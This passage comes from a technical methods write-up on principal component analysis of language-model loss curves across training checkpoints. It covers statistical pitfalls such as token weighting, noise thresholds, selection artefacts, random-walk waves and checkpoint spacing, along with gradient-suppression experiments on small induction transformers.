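An analyst can check a stratum by computing the share of variance that remains after averaging, ‖f̄‖² divided by the average of ‖fᵢ‖², and comparing it with the share in random strata. The random strata should match the real one in number of inputs, token frequencies and positions. If 80% remains in the random strata but only 10% in the real one, the real stratum probably mixes opposite changes, and the analyst should keep its curves separate.

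### Common tokens and inputs that barely moved

Dropping or downweighting common tokens to keep them from obscuring rare behaviours can hide behaviours that mostly affect common tokens. For example, learning to choose "is" or "are" to match the subject changes the predictions of two very frequent words. Closing a quotation or a bracket also depends on frequent tokens. If 95% of a behaviour's squared change falls on the 100 most common types, dropping those types leaves 5% of it. Inverse-frequency weighting has nearly the same effect because, under the Zipf formula, it gives these types about 0.2% of the total weight.

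The analyst can look for this with a weight sweep. If G(natural) and G(equal) are the matrices under natural weights and under equal total weight per token type, each scaled to a trace of 1, the sweep computes the components of

G(z) = (1 − z) G(natural) + z G(equal)

for values of z from 0 to 1. A curve that fades as z rises depends on common tokens. Components can also swap places when their eigenvalues cross, so the analyst should follow each curve by its cosine with the curve at the previous z. Its rank may change even though the curve does not.

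A curve that appears only near z = 1 may be a real rare behaviour or a product of the weights. To help tell which, the analyst can give the extra weight instead to a random group of inputs, matched to the rare stratum in size, frequency and position, and repeat this with perhaps 1,000 such groups. If 200 of them produce a similar curve at least as large, the stratum's defining property doesn't explain the curve.

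Equalising the variance of every input can also hide a behaviour in noise. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs share a learning curve that adds a variance of 9 to each, and that noise adds a variance of 1 to all 1,000. The learning curve makes up 900 of the 1,900 units of variance, or 47%. After equalisation, every input has a variance of 1, and learning makes up 0.9 of that in each of the 100 inputs. Its share of the total therefore falls to 90 out of 1,000, or 9%.

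A softer rule is to divide each input's variance by its squared movement plus a constant. With a constant of 10, learning keeps 34% of the variance in this example. The fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints late in training gives a rough idea of how large the constant should be.

### Weak signals and noisy contexts

Whether PCA can find a weak signal depends on the number of inputs and checkpoints as well as the signal's size. The *spiked covariance model*, a standard model in random matrix theory, makes this precise. Suppose the loss curve for input i is

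fᵢ = aᵢh + εᵢ

where h is the behaviour's curve over training, scaled to length one, aᵢ is its strength on that input, and εᵢ is independent noise with variance σ² at each checkpoint. With T checkpoints and N equally weighted inputs, both large, PCA can detect h only if

average of aᵢ² > σ² √(T/N)

Below this threshold, the leading component is essentially unrelated to h. Above it, the component gradually lines up with h. With q = T/N and the average of aᵢ² equal to ℓσ², the squared cosine between them is

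cos² = (1 − q/ℓ²) / (1 + q/ℓ)

For 154 checkpoints and 10,000 inputs, the threshold is 0.124σ². A signal of twice that strength gives a cosine of about 0.84.

Now suppose only 100 of the 10,000 inputs show the behaviour. Their aᵢ² must exceed 12.4σ² for the average to pass the threshold. If the analyst can recognise those 100 inputs and analyses them alone, aᵢ² only has to exceed 1.24σ². A behaviour with aᵢ² = 5σ² would go undetected in the full sample but would have a cosine of about 0.85 with the first component of the 100-input sample. Detecting it without separating the inputs would take more than 61,600 random contexts.

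The same theory limits how heavily an analyst can weight single contexts. If every curve is pure noise and one context has a weight of w while the others have a weight of 1, that context forms a component of its own once

w > 1 + √(N/T)

In this example, the limit is about nine. The earlier two-group example far exceeded it, because giving each stratum equal total weight gave each rare input 99 times the weight of a common one. At such weights, noise from the rare inputs can easily fill the components just below the real signals.

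To check for this, the analyst can remove contexts one at a time, starting with the one that contributes most to the component. Removing a context only requires subtracting wᵢFᵢFᵢᵀ from G. If the component's direction changes sharply when one context is removed, the component describes that context. The analyst should remove texts from the same website together, because if only one were removed, the others would still support the component.

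The formulas assume that the noise is independent between checkpoints. Real outputs also drift, and drift accumulates into smooth curves that look much more like learning than independent noise does. The threshold is therefore probably too optimistic for a slow change in a real run.

### Inputs chosen for their timing

An analyst who selects inputs because their loss fell at a certain step will get a component that changes at that step. If the loss on every input drops once by the same amount, and the drops are spread evenly over the run, the components look like those of a random walk, and the first explains 61% of the variance. If the analyst keeps only the inputs whose loss dropped between 40% and 50% of the way through the run, the first component falls steeply in that window and explains at least 93% of the variance.

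Noise can produce a smaller version of the same effect. If the losses only fluctuate, the 10% of inputs whose losses fall most between two checkpoints will show an average fall of about 1.75 standard deviations, even though the model learned nothing.

The 40–50% selection also creates a misleading second component, which explains about 4% of the variance. Its curve has a bump in the window, although no input's loss rises and then falls. The bump appears because the loss drops slightly earlier on some inputs than on others.

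*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes the same effect in recordings of neurons. If every input follows the curve z(t) but input i is early by a small time τᵢ, then

z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢ z′(t)

The term z′, the rate of change of z, is largest while learning is fastest and then returns to zero. PCA can turn it into a separate component that looks like a behaviour the network acquired and then lost. In the neural recordings, the second and third components related to the animal's decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and the paper calls them likely artefacts.

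Plotting the raw curves of the inputs with the largest positive and negative loadings usually shows what the component measures. If the model learns one group earlier than the other and neither group's curves have a bump, the component measures a difference in timing.

To avoid selecting on the result, the analyst should split the inputs into two sets before looking at any curves, use the first to choose the strata and weights, and apply them unchanged to the second. Honarvar followed this pattern with the Pythia-70M test texts and labelled later variations of the analysis post hoc.

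Two sets of inputs from one run share that run's chance effects, so a second training seed is a stronger test. The analyst can also repeat the selection for other windows of training. In the evenly spread example, selecting inputs whose drops occur between 20% and 30% of the way through training produces an equally convincing "stage" at 25%.

### Smooth waves from random walks

PCA can produce curves that look like stages even with no selection. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) explains why this happens in a random walk with n steps in many dimensions.

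In such a walk, the steps have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Let S be the matrix that turns a curve over time into its step-by-step changes. Before centring, the temporal Gram matrix is then proportional to

(SᵀS)⁻¹

Apart from one corner, SᵀS has 2s on its diagonal and −1s beside them. Multiplying a curve by this matrix measures how sharply it bends at each point, and the curves that come back unchanged except in scale are waves. A slow wave bends least, so it has the smallest eigenvalue of SᵀS and therefore the largest eigenvalue of the inverse. PCA returns the slowest wave first. For a long walk, the scores and share of variance of component k are

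scores ∝ cos(πkt/n) and share = 6/(π²k²)

The first component falls smoothly from start to finish, and the second falls and then rises back to where it started. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. The parabola's turning point comes halfway through the walk. Other pairs give more elaborate loops called Lissajous curves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula almost perfectly.

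The derivation requires only that the steps have finite variance and that there are far more independent directions than steps. The steps don't have to be Gaussian or equally large in every direction. For network outputs, the second condition means that many outputs must drift independently of one another, and a few hundred inputs from one narrow task may not provide enough of them.

Neuroscience and economics have the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's (2023) demonstration that smooth or time-shifted signals produce oscillating components in neuroscience data. They add that very different datasets can have similar components, so a component's shape is weak evidence of its cause. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, warn economists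 about spurious relationships in large sets of slowly varying series.

A curve that appears under every weighting in the sweep could still be an artefact. If every output follows its own random walk, each input contributes the same pattern to G on average, so the components look the same under any reasonable weights.

But a wave also doesn't show that nothing happened. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed the path of the parameters of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the path strongly resembled a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance. They describe this distribution of variance as that of a random walk with drift (steady movement in one direction). Yet the network had clearly learned a lot, since it classified 71.5% of validation images correctly at the end of training.

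The theory also covers walks in which a force pulls each dimension back toward a central point. If each step undoes a fraction α of the current distance from that point, the walk spreads freely for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about 500 when α is 0.001. It then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre, and its variance is divided more evenly among the components than in a free walk. Outputs that have settled and only fluctuate should therefore give a flatter distribution than outputs that are still drifting.

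The simplest null test simulates random walks with the run's own checkpoint steps, number of inputs and weights. In a stricter test, the analyst takes the real output changes between neighbouring checkpoints, multiplies all the changes in each interval by the same random sign (+1 or −1), adds them up again and repeats the PCA. This preserves the size of every change and the way inputs moved together within each interval, but destroys any consistent direction over time. The real first component will usually pass this test because training does move outputs in a consistent direction, so the test is more informative for later components. It can't rule out a sudden change between two checkpoints, because such a jump remains after the signs are flipped.

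### Checkpoint spacing

Uneven checkpoint spacing gives more weight to periods of training with more saved checkpoints. This weighting applies to checkpoints rather than inputs, so changing the input weights can't undo it.

This probably explains why Carroll and colleagues got different curves when they used only evenly spaced checkpoints. Their full schedule combined one checkpoint every 100 steps with a logarithmic series. Roughly 300 of its 2,203 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 of the 150,000 training steps, compared with only 10 of the 1,501 checkpoints in the evenly spaced series.

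We can estimate the effect by comparing a jump in the outputs just before step 1,000 with one of the same size halfway through training. The early jump contributes about half as much variance as the later one on the full schedule, but less than 3% as much on the evenly spaced schedule. An analyst using even spacing could easily miss a behaviour that the network learned in the first 1,000 steps.

The published comparison has two limitations. Carroll and colleagues smoothed the evenly spaced curves much less than the others, because those curves varied sharply at the early checkpoints. They also compared the plots by eye. Repeating the comparison with the same smoothing and measuring the angle between the components would show how large the difference is.

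Honarvar's experiments with parameter modes in small induction models support the same conclusion. They compared checkpoints 100 steps apart with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. On average, capturing 90% of the behavioral energy took 3 modes at the finer spacing and 2 at the coarser one. But the leading five modes from the two schedules had an average squared cosine of only 0.53, where 1 would mean identical subspaces. The finding that a few modes suffice was therefore more stable than the modes themselves.

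An analyst can make an uneven schedule represent training time by weighting each checkpoint by the number of steps it stands for. This isn't always better, because networks often change fastest early in training. It makes more sense to report both the weighted and unweighted results and say which one fits the research question. The random-walk null must use the same schedule and weights, because uneven spacing also distorts the waves that a random walk produces.

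### Comparison with a separately measured behaviour

A component is more convincing if it agrees with a measurement that was not used in the PCA. For copying, this could be the accuracy on repeated random tokens, and for memorization, the difference between seen and unseen texts. A high correlation over training is weak evidence, though, because almost any two curves that rise steadily will correlate. A match in the timing of a specific event is stronger evidence because it is less likely to happen by chance.

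Carroll and colleagues could check timing unusually well because their seven models, with 16 to 128 tasks, had their lowest loss on new tasks at different steps, from about 2,600 to 14,700. The turning points in the second component occurred at matching times. They say they trusted the turning points only because of this match with a separate loss. A match in one model could have been luck, but random-walk waves alone would not explain why the turning point moved later with the loss minimum as the number of tasks grew.

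### Suppressing modes during training

Interventions can provide stronger evidence than comparing curves. If a direction matters for learning a behaviour, blocking it should make the behaviour harder to learn. Honarvar tested this on the small induction task described earlier, using one-layer transformers with 13,472 parameters and five random seeds.

He first trained each model normally for 10,000 steps and ranked its parameter modes by their effect on the outputs. He then restarted training from the same initial parameters and removed every gradient's component along the leading modes, so the parameters could never move in those directions. The table shows average accuracy on 216 held-out sequences when he suppressed only one mode.

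| Suppressed direction | Accuracy at step 7,000 | Accuracy at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Leading mode | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Mode with similar parameter movement but less effect on the outputs | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| Leading mode with its parameters shuffled within each tensor | 95.7% | 99.5% |

Suppressing three leading modes gave 21.5% at step 7,000, and suppressing five gave 38.6%. The controls with similar parameter movement stayed between 86% and 89% for all three numbers of modes tested. Shuffling did no harm, although it changed which parameters moved together while keeping the mode's length within each tensor (a block of the network's parameters). The result therefore depends on the specific pattern of parameters, and the amount of movement doesn't explain it.

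This is good evidence that ranking modes by their effect on outputs found directions that matter for learning this task. It doesn't show that the models could never learn without them, because training stopped at step 10,000 and some suppressed models might have recovered later. The damage also didn't grow steadily with the number of modes, and the controls varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 18 points at step 7,000. Honarvar needed a completed run to find the modes, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could identify them in advance.

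The experiment doesn't validate checkpoint-trajectory PCA either, because the modes are directions in parameter space and an output component doesn't specify which parameters to block. Honarvar also didn't vary the input weights. To test a weighting, an analyst could rank the modes once on ordinary inputs and once on inputs weighted toward a rare behaviour, then block a mode that ranks much higher the second time. If the weighting identified a mode that the rare behaviour depends on, blocking it should impair that behaviour more than general performance, and more than blocking modes chosen with random strata of the same size.
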